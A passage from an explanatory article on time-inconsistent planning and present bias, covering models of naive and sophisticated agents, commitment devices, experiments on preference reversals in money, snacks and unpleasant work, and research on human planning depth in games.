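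In tasks with no last step, an agent that foresees its own later choices may still have more than one plan it would keep to. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that can stop at step 1 for a reward of 1/2, at step 2 for 2/3, at step 3 for 3/4 and so on, and that cares only about the current step and the next. It waits if it expects to stop at the next step, and stops now if it expects to wait then. It can therefore plan to stop at odd steps and wait at even ones, or the reverse, and would have no reason to depart from either plan. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, under broad conditions, an agent has at least one plan it would keep to, but different plans can bring different rewards.

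### How large can the loss grow?

The film example has only four weeks. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a longer task as a graph, in which each point is a stage and each arrow is a step with a cost. A naive agent with a present bias counts the cost of the next step in full and multiplies all later costs by β. It takes the first step of the route with the lowest total under this weighting, then compares the remaining routes again.

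One of their graphs has three routes to the goal:

- Route 1 has costs of 16, 2 and 2, for a total of 20.
- Route 2 has costs of 8, 8 and 8, for a total of 24.
- Route 3 has costs of 8, 2 and 16, for a total of 26, and shares its first step with route 2.

With β = 1/2, routes 1, 2 and 3 appear to cost 18, 16 and 17, so the agent sets out on route 2. After the first step, finishing route 2 appears to cost 8 + 4 = 12, while finishing route 3 appears to cost 2 + 8 = 10. The agent switches to route 3, which costs 26 in total, when it could have taken a route that costs 20.

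This graph has only one switch point, at β = 2/3. Agents with β above 2/3 take route 1, while those below it plan to take route 2 but end up on route 3, so no agent completes route 2. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, as β varies from 0 to 1, naive agents take at most as many different paths as there are arrows in the graph.

A biased agent may also start a task that it will not finish. Suppose the first step of a task costs 1, the second costs 4, and finishing brings a reward of 7. With β = 1/2, the agent counts the reward as 3.5 and the total cost as 1 + 2 = 3, so it starts. At the second step, the cost counts in full, as 4, and the reward still counts as 3.5, so the agent gives up.

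The loss can grow exponentially with the number of stages. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who kept putting off posting a parcel. Suppose finishing a task takes 1 unit of effort now and 50% more after each delay, while waiting takes none. To an agent with β = 1/2, finishing at the next step always seems to take 75% of the effort of finishing now, so it waits. If it can delay at most ten times, the task ends up taking about 58 units, and with 20 delays it takes about 3,325.

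Kleinberg and Oren show that a loss can grow this quickly only in graphs that contain a large structure of the same kind, a long chain of stages where the agent can move on to the next stage or take a separate route to the finish. In a task without such a structure, the loss may still be large, but it can't keep growing exponentially as the number of stages increases.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) extends the model to agents that foresee their own bias, and proves that such an agent's total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible, however long the task is. The proof works backwards from the finish. Suppose the limit holds from every later stage, and the lowest-cost route from the present stage has a first step that costs c and later steps that cost C. If the agent takes that first step, its later costs will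 be at most C/β. The agent counts the present step at 1/β times its cost relative to later ones, so taking this step appears to cost at most (c + C)/β in total. The apparent cost of the option it chooses can be no higher than that, and the true cost is never more than the apparent cost, so the limit holds at the present stage too.

When the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs, the limits are reversed. A naive agent always gets at least a fraction β of the best possible reward, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small fraction. The table shows the case where β = 1/2, the agent can delay up to ten times, and the amount grows by 50% with each delay.

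| | Best possible | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost starts at 1 and grows | pays 1 | pays 57.7 | pays 1 |
| Reward starts at 1 and grows | gets 57.7 | gets 38.4 | gets 1 |

An agent can also know it has a bias but misjudge its strength. Kleinberg and colleagues find that when only costs are at stake, underestimating the bias by any amount can lead to exponential losses, just as complete naivety can. An agent that overestimates its bias never incurs more than 1/β′ times the lowest cost, where β′ is the value it believes it has. In the worst case, then, an agent facing a series of costs is safer overestimating its bias than underestimating it.

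Sophisticated agents can respond to incentives in odd ways. Suppose the first step of a task takes 3 units of effort. The agent can then finish immediately with 3 more units, or wait without effort and finish later with 5. With β = 1/2, it weighs immediate effort twice as heavily as later effort.

- With a reward of 9, the agent knows that it would never pay the 5, because an immediate cost of 5 counts as 10. It would therefore finish for 3. The whole task appears to cost 6 + 3 = 9, so it starts.
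- With a reward of 10, it would be willing to pay the 5 later. After the first step it would therefore wait, since 5 later looks better than 3 now, which counts as 6. The whole task now appears to cost 6 + 5 = 11, so it doesn't start.
- With a reward of 11, it starts again, and pays 8 instead of 6.

Even a weak bias can cause a large loss over enough steps. Lattimore and Hutter prove an upper limit on how much a naive agent loses, judged by its initial preferences. The limit depends on how much the agent's weights change from step to step. If β = 0.99 and each reward is between 0 and 1, the limit is about 0.01 per step, so over 100 steps the agent could lose as much as one full reward. The same result means that tiny rounding errors in the weights cause little loss in a short task.

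### Can a falling discount rate be reasonable?

A discount rate that falls with delay may reflect uncertainty about risk. In 1998, P. D. Sozou showed that an agent can arrive at hyperbolic discounting if it does not know how likely it is to lose a reward while it waits.

Suppose there is a constant risk λ of losing the reward at any moment, so the reward survives for D days with probability e^(−λD). If the agent knew λ, it would discount exponentially. If it doesn't, it has to average over the possible values. Suppose it believes that λ follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small risks are more likely than large ones. The expected chance of survival is then

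∫₀^∞ e^(−λD) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (D + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kD).

This is exactly the hyperbolic weight. The rate falls with delay because a reward at high risk will probably disappear early, so one that lasts a long time is probably at low risk. Other beliefs about λ give different curves, but the rate still falls as long as the agent is unsure of the risk.

This can explain why someone would take 50 now over 100 in ten days, yet choose 100 in 30 days over 50 in 20. It doesn't explain why they would abandon a plan to wait. If 20 days pass and the rewards are still available, the agent has learned that the risk is probably low. Its beliefs about λ still follow an exponential distribution, but the mean has fallen to

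k / (1 + 20k).

With k = 0.2, the mean falls from 0.2 to 0.04. When the 50 is due, the agent now values the 100 at 100/1.4, or about 71.4, and still prefers to wait. The later reward is worth 1.43 times the sooner one, as it was 20 days earlier.

This holds for any beliefs about the risk, provided the same risk applies to both rewards. If the agent sees that the rewards have survived t days, the chance that a reward survives until a given later date becomes its original chance divided by the original chance of surviving t days. The agent therefore divides both rewards' weights by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. An unchanging ratio is Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency. If the agent can't see whether the rewards have survived, it doesn't update the weights, so the ratio still stays the same.

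To reverse its choice, the agent would have to forget the evidence of the past 20 days and start again with k = 0.2. If it expected a fresh, independent risk every day, it could reasonably ignore that evidence, but it would then discount exponentially, because its expected chance of surviving each day would be 1/1.2, or about 83%. When the 50 is due, it would value 100 ten days later at only 16.2, so it would plan to take the 50 from the start.

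An agent can still have good reason to change its mind if it learns something it didn't expect. Someone who plans to retire at 65 may decide to work longer after finding out they are in unusually good health. This isn't time inconsistency, because the new information changes which plan is best.

### Commitment devices

An agent that expects to change its mind for no good reason can try to prevent this with what economists call a commitment device. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of Christmas clubs, savings schemes that hold people's money until December. People who choose such schemes probably foresee their own bias, because a time-consistent agent gains nothing from having fewer options and a naive one sees no need to limit them.

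In the film example, a sophisticated person could rule out going in week 3, perhaps by promising to work that Saturday. They would then wait in week 1 and again in week 2, because the films in those weeks are worth 3 and 5, both less than half of 13, or 6.5. As a result, they would see the film worth 13 instead of the one worth 3.

A naive person would benefit from the same restriction but wouldn't ask for it, because they already expect to wait until week 4. Someone else may have to impose it. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who must complete two projects during a three-week course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both. Passing is worth 16 units, and β is 1/2.

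In week 1, the student does nothing and plans to do one project in each of the next two weeks. In week 2, doing one project now and one later seems to take 4 + 2 = 6 units of effort, while leaving both until week 3 seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so they wait. In week 3, doing both takes 9 units, but passing counts as only 8, so they drop the course. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of week 2, the student does one project in each of weeks 2 and 3 and passes.

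Kleinberg and colleagues compare three kinds of commitment device for sophisticated agents that collect rewards:

- An agent can pay at the start to increase later rewards. This helps a great deal in some tasks, but in others the agent still gets only an exponentially small fraction of the best reward.
- An agent can add shortcuts that skip stages where it would stop too soon. With the right shortcuts, it is sure to get at least β/n of the best reward, where n is the number of stages.
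- An agent can remove some of its options. Removing a small share of them is enough to ensure that the fraction it gets shrinks only as a power of n, instead of exponentially.

In the example where the reward grows by 50% with each delay, the sophisticated agent takes the reward of 1 immediately. If it removes the option of stopping after nine delays, it waits for the full 57.7.

A commitment device has to be strong enough to hold when the temptation arrives. The hyperbolic agent from the earlier example, with k = 0.2, can have 50 or, ten days later, 100. Twenty days before the 50 is due, it would pay up to 4.3 to make sure it waits for the 100. On the day the 50 is due, it would pay up to 16.7 to get out of the commitment. An immediate fine for taking the 50 would therefore have to be more than 16.7. If the fine were due ten days later, it would have to be more than 50, because the agent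 discounts the fine too.

A binding commitment also prevents the agent from responding to news. Suppose the agent has made it impossible to take the 50 and then learns that the 100 may never arrive. If the chance of receiving the 100 is less than 70%, the agent would have done better to keep the 50 available, even by the preferences it had 20 days in advance.

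## How do people choose between sooner and later rewards?

Most people want extra money for waiting, and the extra they ask for per month falls as the wait gets longer. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same pattern, so many researchers expect people to plan to wait for the larger reward, then choose the smaller one when it is almost available. People do this with snacks. With money, studies that followed the same people over time have found some switching to the smaller, sooner reward and others switching to the larger, later one.

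### How experimenters measure a discount rate

In the standard experiment, people make a long series of choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022, *In search of the preference reversal zone*) asked people to choose between an immediate sum and an imaginary £1,000 after a delay. They used five delays, from one week to two years, and offered eight immediate sums at each delay, from £5 to £1,000.

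Suppose someone would take £700 now over £1,000 in a year, but would wait if the immediate offer were only £550. Some amount between the two, say £625, would be as good to them as the delayed £1,000. Researchers call this amount the indifference point. If the person discounts at a constant rate, their discount factor γ is 0.625^(1/12), or about 0.962 per month. If they discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward at delay D by 1/(1 + kD), then k is 0.05 per month.

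One indifference point can't show which curve is right, because both pass through it. The curves differ at other delays. If the £1,000 were two years away, it would be worth £391 now at the constant rate and £455 on the hyperbolic curve. Experimenters therefore find the indifference point at several delays and choose the curve that fits them best.

People's answers are often erratic. Glautier and colleagues excluded 89 of the 282 people who finished this part of the experiment because they failed a standard check that a reward's value falls more or less steadily with delay.

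### Rates that vary with the delay, the amount and the sign

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the median answers and the annual discount rates they imply:

| Wait | Median sum wanted | Implied annual rate | Discount factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $30 | 277% | 0.06 |
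| 1 year | $60 | 139% | 0.25 |
| 3 years | $100 | 63% | 0.53 |

The rates assume continuous compounding, so the first is ln(30/15)/0.25, or 2.77 per year. Someone who always discounted at that rate would want $240 to wait one year and more than $61,000 to wait three.

These answers don't prove that people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future, because the waits that reach further into the future are also longer. The psychologist Daniel Read pointed out in 2001 that nearly all studies of falling rates had this problem. People might discount any short interval steeply, whenever it starts. An experimenter can test this by asking about the first half of a year, the second half and the whole year. Hyperbolic discounting predicts a higher rate for the first half than for the second. If only the length of the interval matters, both halves have the same high rate and the whole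 year has a lower one. According to *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 2008), the length of the interval could explain the results once researchers separated it from how far in the future the interval was.

People also tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses, as Frederick and Loewenstein note. Because of the size effect, an agent can reverse its choice as time passes even if its discount rate for each reward is constant. Suppose an agent discounts a reward of 65 at γ = 0.9 per day and a reward of 100, which comes ten days later, at γ = 0.95. Two days before the 65 is available, the agent values the rewards at 52.7 and 54.0 and plans to wait for the 100. When the 65 becomes available, it values them at 65 and 59.9 and takes the 65.

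In the final sample of Glautier and colleagues, the average discount rate for £820 was about one and a half times the rate for £1,000. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had already excluded everyone whose rate under constant discounting was not higher for the smaller sum. Before that exclusion, 109 of 193 people (56%) had a higher rate for the smaller sum. The two sums were close, so a strong effect would have been surprising.

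In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) tested 13,629 people in 61 countries, using local currencies. They found similar anomalies in temporal discounting around the world. Choices did not differ significantly between income groups, but they varied with a country's economic inequality and financial conditions.

### When the value of a sequence is not the sum of its parts

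The standard model weights each reward by its delay and adds up the results. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, show that this model fails even when the rewards are two dinners. They asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between a free meal at a fancy French restaurant and one at a local Greek restaurant, and 86% preferred the French meal. Of these, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when the students were given both meals, a month apart, 57% chose to have the Greek meal first.

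Let F and G be the values of the French and Greek meals, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights for one and two months. A student who wants the French meal sooner must have w₁ greater than w₂. Having the French meal first is then better than having it last by

(w₁F + w₂G) − (w₁G + w₂F) = (w₁ − w₂)(F − G),

which is positive. The student should therefore put the French meal first, whatever the exact weights. The percentages mean that at least 37% of those who preferred French food gave both of the conflicting answers.

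The students' choices changed in the same way when "dinner at home" replaced the Greek meal. Most people eat at home on most nights, so this added almost nothing to the options except a reminder that the French meal was part of a sequence.

The timing of events also affects whether people choose to get an unpleasant one over with first. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the options were this weekend and the next, 90% chose to see the aunt first. When the options were this weekend and one 26 weeks away, only 52% did. When the options were two consecutive weekends about half a year away, 83% did.

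Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that no set of weights can explain the typical answers. If people always want the aunt first on neighbouring weekends, each weekend must have more weight than the one before, so a weekend in 26 weeks must have more weight than this one. They take the answers to the middle question to show the opposite. But a bare majority (25 visitors) still put the aunt first there, so the contradiction applies only to people who put the friends first in that question and the aunt first in the others. At least 21% of the visitors must have done so.

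People can show the same preference for improvement when the reward is money. In a 1991 study that Frederick and Loewenstein describe, 83% of people preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. If the salary changes by $1,000 a year and savings earn 5%, the falling salary is worth nearly $900 more today. Someone who took it could save part of the early pay and spend more each year.

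People may like rising sequences because they enjoy looking forward to the best part, or because each step up feels like a gain. They may also assume that the trend will continue after the sequence ends. But the preference depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Frederick and Loewenstein asked 100 people who were waiting for possible jury duty how they would spread 30 massages, 30 films and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Across the three tasks, 47% of the sequences were roughly flat, 27% got worse and 26% got better. A choice between a rising and a falling salary draws attention to the trend, whereas dividing up a fixed total makes it obvious that a better later year means a worse earlier one.

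The same people's answers about massages and headaches were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. If a single discount factor governed both of a person's choices, those who moved massages forward should also have put headaches off. On average, people assigned the most headaches to the first year (6.4) and the second most to the last (5.8). Apparently some wanted to get them over with, and others wanted to delay them.

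### Do people change their minds as a reward comes near?

Much of the evidence for reversals comes from questions that people answer on a single day. In a 1995 experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma, 82% of people chose the smaller of two sums when it was available immediately and the larger one came four weeks later. When both sums were delayed by another 26 weeks, only 37% chose the smaller. In another study from that year, 34 of 36 people switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as both delays got shorter.

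These results show that people treat near and distant choices differently, but not that they will abandon a plan. *Four days later in Cincinnati* (Read, Frederick and Airoldi, 2012) gives the example of a boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks. He might choose $100 now over $110 in four weeks, to buy her a present. He might also choose $110 in 30 weeks over $100 in 26, because both come after the birthday. After 26 weeks the birthday will still be behind him, so he has no reason to switch to the $100.

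Read and colleagues therefore had people make the same choice again as the dates approached. In their first test, 128 people chose between sums that were £1 and one week apart, and each week one participant in fifteen was paid according to one of their choices. In the first week, 47% took £20 within a day over £21 in a week, while 38% took £21 in one week over £22 in two. Choosing the smaller sum more often when it is immediate is the usual sign of hyperbolic discounting. A week later, when the £21 was available within a day, 41% took it. For the two later pairs of sums, the share choosing the smaller one barely changed between the first week and the week when it became immediate.

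In the second test, 201 people chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five weeks. Three weeks later they could choose again, this time between $20 within an hour and $21 in two weeks. The choice was hypothetical for 65 of them, 60 had a one-in-ten chance of receiving what they chose, and 76 were sure to receive it. Read and colleagues made sure someone was always available to send the certificates.

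The table compares these tests with three earlier studies that also let people revise a choice. For snacks, the "sooner" option is chocolate or nuts and the "later" one is fruit.

| Participants and reward | Changed to the sooner option | Changed to the later option |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in a substance-abuse programme, money | 26 | 4 |
| MBA students, money | 29 | 66 |
| 200 people, snacks | 70 | 5 |
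| First test by Read and colleagues, money | 44 | 42 |
| Second test by Read and colleagues, gift certificates | 19 | 20 |

In the two tests by Read and colleagues, people changed their minds in about a fifth of cases, and only about half of those changes went the way hyperbolic discounting predicts, or roughly 10% of all cases. Read and colleagues estimate that in the wider population, between 43% and 58% of changes would go towards the sooner reward. The true range is probably somewhat wider, because each person in the first test is counted three times. These figures are still hard to reconcile with a strong pull towards the sooner reward, though a weak one is possible. Some of the people who made the same choice both times also said that the immediate $20 had become more attractive, but not enough to change their choice.

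The two studies in which money produced lopsided results were run in unusual circumstances. The patients first chose between a sum on Friday and 25% more on Monday, and could revise the choice on Friday. Patients who had taken part before, or had watched others, knew that the first choice was not binding. The patients had plenty of chances to talk among themselves, as did the MBA students. Read and colleagues suspect that talking pushed the patients towards cash for the weekend and the students towards the better return, but they did not test this.

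In the snack study, about half of the participants chose fruit a week ahead, but only 17% took it when the time came. Hunger explains part of this. Among those who were hungry at both choices, 78% picked the unhealthy snack a week in advance, compared with 26% of those who had recently eaten both times. The delay was the same for both groups. Seeing and smelling a snack may also arouse an appetite that people did not have when they made the plan.

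People can also change their minds because they learn something. A 1984 study found that many women who had decided against anaesthesia in childbirth asked for it once labour became painful. Researchers often cite this as an example of hyperbolic discounting, but Read and colleagues point out that almost all of those who changed their minds were first-time mothers. Women who had given birth before mostly kept to their decision.

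### Can a person's discount rate predict when they will reverse?

If hyperbolic discounting causes reversals, a person's fitted discount curve should predict which pairs of rewards will produce them. Glautier and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher, who compared people's choices with and without an extra 60-day delay before both rewards. When the fitted curve predicted a reversal, most people kept the same preference. Those who changed were as likely to change in the opposite direction as in the predicted one.

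Kable and Glimcher did not allow for the effect of a reward's size, so Glautier and colleagues measured separate discount rates for £820 and £1,000 in each of 107 people. For each person, they then calculated three sets of delays: one that should reverse their preference, one that should make them choose the larger sum both times, and one that should make them choose the smaller both times. They did this once with hyperbolic curves and once with constant discount rates.

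People mostly chose consistently in the two sets where they were expected to. In the third set, very few people reversed their choice, whichever curve was used to set the delays. Most took the smaller sum both times.

Their choices may still reverse. People took the larger sum at shorter delays and the smaller sum at longer ones, so each person's reversals may have been at delays between those tested. The delays averaged 4.3 months in the first part of the experiment but 54.4 months in the second, far outside the range where there was evidence for the curves. The experiment also took about 15 minutes, so nobody waited for a reward to come nearer.

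The comparison between the curves was inconclusive too. The hyperbolic curve predicted the second set of choices better for 75 of the 107 people, but a single constant rate per person gave the best overall fit across both parts of the experiment.

### Money and unpleasant work

Money is a poor test of present bias because people don't have to spend it on the day they receive it. Someone who can borrow at 10% a year is better off waiting for a payment that grows by 20% a year, however much they want to spend today, because they can borrow against the larger sum.

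Unpleasant work avoids this problem because nobody can store or trade it. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, had students in Bologna rank three dates for listening to 20 minutes of annoying noise: that day, two weeks later or four weeks later. The payment was the same whenever they listened. Under any discount curve that falls with delay, someone who only discounts future discomfort should put the noise off as long as possible. Only 11 of 161 students ranked the dates that way, and two thirds wanted to listen the same day.

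A die then decided when each student would listen, with better odds for the dates they preferred. Two weeks later, the 90 who had not yet heard the noise ranked the remaining dates again. This gave Casari and Dragone three decisions to compare:

- Decision A, on the first day: listen today or in two weeks?
- Decision B, on the first day: listen in two weeks or in four?
- Decision C, two weeks later: listen today or in two weeks?

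A and B differed for 41% of the students, A and C for 39%, and B and C for 22%. Only a difference between B and C shows that a student departed from a plan. Of the 72 students who had planned to listen in two weeks, 13 (18%) put it off when the day came. Of the 18 who had planned to wait four weeks, 7 (39%) decided to listen early. If present bias were the main cause, one would expect the opposite pattern.

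A changing discount rate could make B differ from A and C, but it could not make A differ from C, because those two decisions involve the same delays. Only 11 of the 90 students chose differently in B alone. Another 26 chose differently in A alone, which suggests that something about the first day affected their choice. Casari and Dragone think that uncertainty about how unpleasant the task would be on a given day plays a large part. Consistent with this, 38% of the students they asked were willing to pay for the right to revise their ranking later.

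People show more present bias over work than over money. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people divide tedious computer tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again on the earlier date. When the earlier date arrived, people postponed more of the work than they had planned. The estimate of β, which is 1 without present bias, was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money. Those with more present bias over work were more likely to accept a binding commitment to their original plan.

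*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates of β from 28 articles. In every study, people divided a budget between an earlier and a later date. The average estimate showed present bias, but the results varied widely, mainly with whether the reward was money. The difference between monetary and non-monetary rewards shrank after Imai and colleagues corrected for apparent selective reporting of stronger results.

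### Is it a taste for the present?

The simplest explanation is that people care more about what they experience now. If they know this about themselves, they should sometimes want to restrict their own later choices. The commitments in the experiment by Augenblick and colleagues fit this prediction well. In the noise experiment, by contrast, 44 of the 114 students were willing to pay for flexibility, while 28 raised the penalty they would face for refusing to listen.

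If people have a taste for the present, their choices should also shift towards the sooner reward as it approaches, even when they learn nothing new. This happened in tests with work and snacks, but not in the two money tests by Read and colleagues. That may be because money is not itself an experience, so an immediate payment does not satisfy an immediate desire. If so, something else must cause the steep early discounting in money experiments such as Thaler's.

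### Perceived risk

A person may prefer immediate money because a promised payment might not arrive. Read and colleagues compare an immediate reward to cash and a delayed one to a post-dated cheque. Suppose someone thinks any such cheque has a 90% chance of clearing. A cheque for $110 is then worth $99 on average, so they take $100 in cash. If the $100 is also paid by post-dated cheque, it is worth only $90 on average, so they choose the $110 cheque.

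As with Sozou's unknown risk, a person can then make different choices about near and distant rewards on the same day, but has no reason to abandon a plan unless their view of the risk changes. This matches the first test by Read and colleagues, where people chose the smaller sum most often when it was immediate, but did not become more likely to choose it as its date approached.

The clearest way to isolate the effect of risk would be to vary how much people trust that they will be paid, while keeping the dates and amounts the same. If people prefer immediate money because they doubt the later payment will arrive, a credible guarantee should remove most of that preference. The guarantee would make no difference to someone who simply wants the money sooner.

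### Noisy foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that an agent can care equally about every date and still appear to discount. In their model, the agent imagines a future reward and arrives at an estimate s, which is the true value u plus a random error. The variance of this error grows in proportion to the delay t. The agent also knows from experience that rewards of this kind have an average value of μ. The less reliable its estimate, the more it should rely on this average, so its best guess is

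μ + (s − μ)/(1 + αt),

where α is the variance that each step of delay adds to the error, divided by the variance of the rewards themselves. If μ is zero, the guess is on average u/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic curve with k = α. With α = 0.2 per day, a reward of 100 that is ten days away seems to be worth 33.3 on average, as it did for the hyperbolic agent in the earlier example.

An agent that is biased towards immediate rewards, and foresees this bias, wants to commit itself to waiting. An agent with noisy foresight doesn't want to commit, even though its choices reverse in the same way, because it expects to see the options more clearly later. Reversals without demand for commitment would therefore favour noisy foresight over present bias as the explanation, although present-biased people who don't foresee their bias wouldn't seek commitment either.

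Rewards that are worse than average provide a sharper test. Suppose μ = 1 and α = 0.1. At a delay of ten steps, a reward worth 3 seems to be worth 2, but a reward worth 0.5 seems to be worth 0.75. A preference for sooner rewards can only make the second reward seem worth less than 0.5.

The model also predicts that people will discount less when they have more experience with a choice or more time to think about it. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study of monkeys that appeared to discount by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, enough to remove 99% of a reward's value in about 45 seconds. In a foraging task with the same timing, the monkeys hardly discounted at all. This difference is hard to explain by a fixed preference for sooner rewards.

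Noisy foresight is a less convincing explanation when the reward is money, since the experimenter states the exact amount. But people may still be unsure what they will need the money for. One participant in the second test by Read and colleagues switched to the immediate $20 after realising her husband's birthday was coming up.

### The difficulty of the calculation

People may also discount hyperbolically because they are bad at compounding. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. They asked what $50 was worth after it had shrunk by 4% twelve times, rather than what $50 in 12 months was worth. Because they paid the reduced sum immediately, the right answer, about $30.64, did not depend on patience.

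People made the same kind of error in both tasks. They undervalued sums that shrank only a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, which produces a hyperbolic curve. Fitting the β–δ model to these answers gave a β of 0.85, which researchers would read as strong present bias in an ordinary experiment.

This result distinguishes the difficulty of the calculation from the other explanations, because no preference about time, risk or foresight can affect a payment that arrives immediately. Enke and colleagues also found that people who were confident in their choices discounted at a nearly constant rate, and that discounting became more hyperbolic when the amounts or delays were written as algebraic expressions. In related work, Enke and Graeber found that people who were less sure of their choices were more likely to follow expert advice.

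Mistakes of this kind probably account for much of the curve in money experiments, but not for all differences between people. Among the 500 people who did both tasks, the correlation between their answers was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Compounding also doesn't help explain why someone plans to eat an apple and then takes the chocolate. Enke and colleagues recommend measuring present bias over money by moving both payments later by the same amount, because they found that calculation errors did not distort this comparison.

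### Attention

Wang (2025), in *An Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, proposes that people have a limited amount of attention to divide among the dates in a sequence, and that they undervalue whatever receives little of it. Larger rewards attract more attention, and every extra date takes some away from the others. The weight on the reward at date t is

wₜ = dₜe^(uₜ/λ) / Σ dₛe^(uₛ/λ),

where the sum runs over all dates s in the sequence, uₜ is the value of the reward at date t, dₜ is an ordinary discount weight, and λ controls how strongly large rewards draw attention.

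Suppose someone has no ordinary discounting, so every dₜ is 1, and λ is 100. They can have £100 today or £120 in 25 weeks, with the 25 weeks counted as one step. The £100 is the only item in its sequence, so it has a weight of 1 and a value of 100. The £120 shares attention with the empty date before it, so it has a weight of 0.77 and a value of about 92. The person takes the £100. If the experimenter instead describes the first option as "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", the £100 also shares attention, its value falls to about 73, and the person waits for the £120.

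Experiments have repeatedly found that mentioning the zero makes people more patient, which psychologists call the hidden-zero effect. This is good evidence that attention matters, because the change in wording doesn't alter the dates, amounts or risk. It does not confirm this particular formula, since other models of attention could produce the same result.

A better test would be a less familiar prediction about what happens when both rewards are delayed further by the same amount. Hyperbolic discounting implies that people become more patient, but in Wang's model they can become less patient if the gap between the two dates is large compared with the difference in value between the rewards.

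## How far ahead do people plan, and are deeper planners more patient?

In board games and puzzles, people usually plan a few moves ahead, and they plan further with practice. There is only weak evidence that people who think further ahead are more willing to wait for a reward. A study of 168 people found no link between planning and patience, and the studies that suggest a link are small or measure something slightly different.

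### Inferring depth from moves

Nobody can observe planning depth directly, so researchers build models that plan to different depths and check which model best predicts a person's choices. In *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making in old age* (2023), Steffen, Marković and colleagues had people fly a spaceship between six planets. The type of planet they landed on determined how much fuel they gained or lost. At each step they could move to the next planet for 2 units of fuel or jump to a more distant one for 5, and they had two or three steps to collect as much fuel as possible.

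For each depth d, the researchers calculated ΔQ(d), which is how much better jumping looks than moving to someone who plans d steps ahead. Leaving out a term for a general liking for one of the actions, their model gives the probability of a jump as

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔQ(d))),

where β measures how closely the person's choices follow these values. (It has nothing to do with the β of present bias.) Suppose jumping looks 4 units worse than moving over one step but 6 units better over three. With β = 0.5, a one-step planner jumps 12% of the time and a three-step planner 95%, so a jump is good evidence of deeper planning. With β = 0.1 the chances are 40% and 65%, and a single jump reveals little. Researchers therefore need many choices from each person, especially if the person chooses erratically.

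A task with three steps also can't distinguish someone who can plan three steps ahead from someone who can plan ten. van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, therefore studied a variant of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a larger board. Their model chooses a move as follows:

1. It scores positions by simple features, such as two or three of a player's pieces in a line, and sometimes overlooks a feature.
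2. It extends the most promising line of play found so far by one more move.
3. It discards moves that look much worse than the best one.
4. It repeats this until it stops, then plays the move with the highest score.

The researchers fit the model to a player's moves and measure how far ahead the fitted model searches. They found that players search deeper as they gain expertise. Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that even a fairly modest amount of practice can increase planning depth.

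*Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) reports that early chess studies found no difference in search depth between stronger and weaker players, probably because they used a single, fairly simple position. Later studies with other positions found that better players search deeper. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) cites classic estimates that top players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, and reports that depth in the 2023 study levelled off at a similar point. It also cites an estimate of 13.8 moves for grandmasters, so the figure depends heavily on the position and the method.

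Search is only part of expertise. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) describes a long debate over whether experts play better mainly because they look further ahead or because they recognise patterns. A player who recognises a strong position can more accurately judge the positions where their search ends, and so needs less search to find a good move.

### How beginners think about a new game

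People who have never played a game seem to look only one move ahead at a time. For *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented or adapted 121 board games, most of them new to the participants. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and, without playing, judged how likely each side was to win.

The researchers compared these judgements with several models. Their own model simulates about six complete games. It chooses each move with some randomness, using a one-step lookahead based on whether the move helps the player making it or blocks the opponent. The table shows how much of the variation in people's judgements each model accounts for.

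| Model | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead, with randomness | 81% |
| About five steps of lookahead, with a more expert scoring rule | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, a much more intensive method | 60% |
| One step of lookahead, without randomness | 53% |
| Random moves | 47% |

People's judgements were only consistent enough for a model to account for about 82%, so the one-step model did almost as well as any model could. The five-step model differs from it in both depth and scoring rule, but Collins and colleagues found that changing the depth alone also made the fit worse.

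In the model that fits these beginners best, they consider the distant future by imagining whole games, but they choose each imagined move with very little thought. These imagined games resemble the random runs that Laidlaw and colleagues used in place of a deeper search.

### Do people plan further when a problem requires it?

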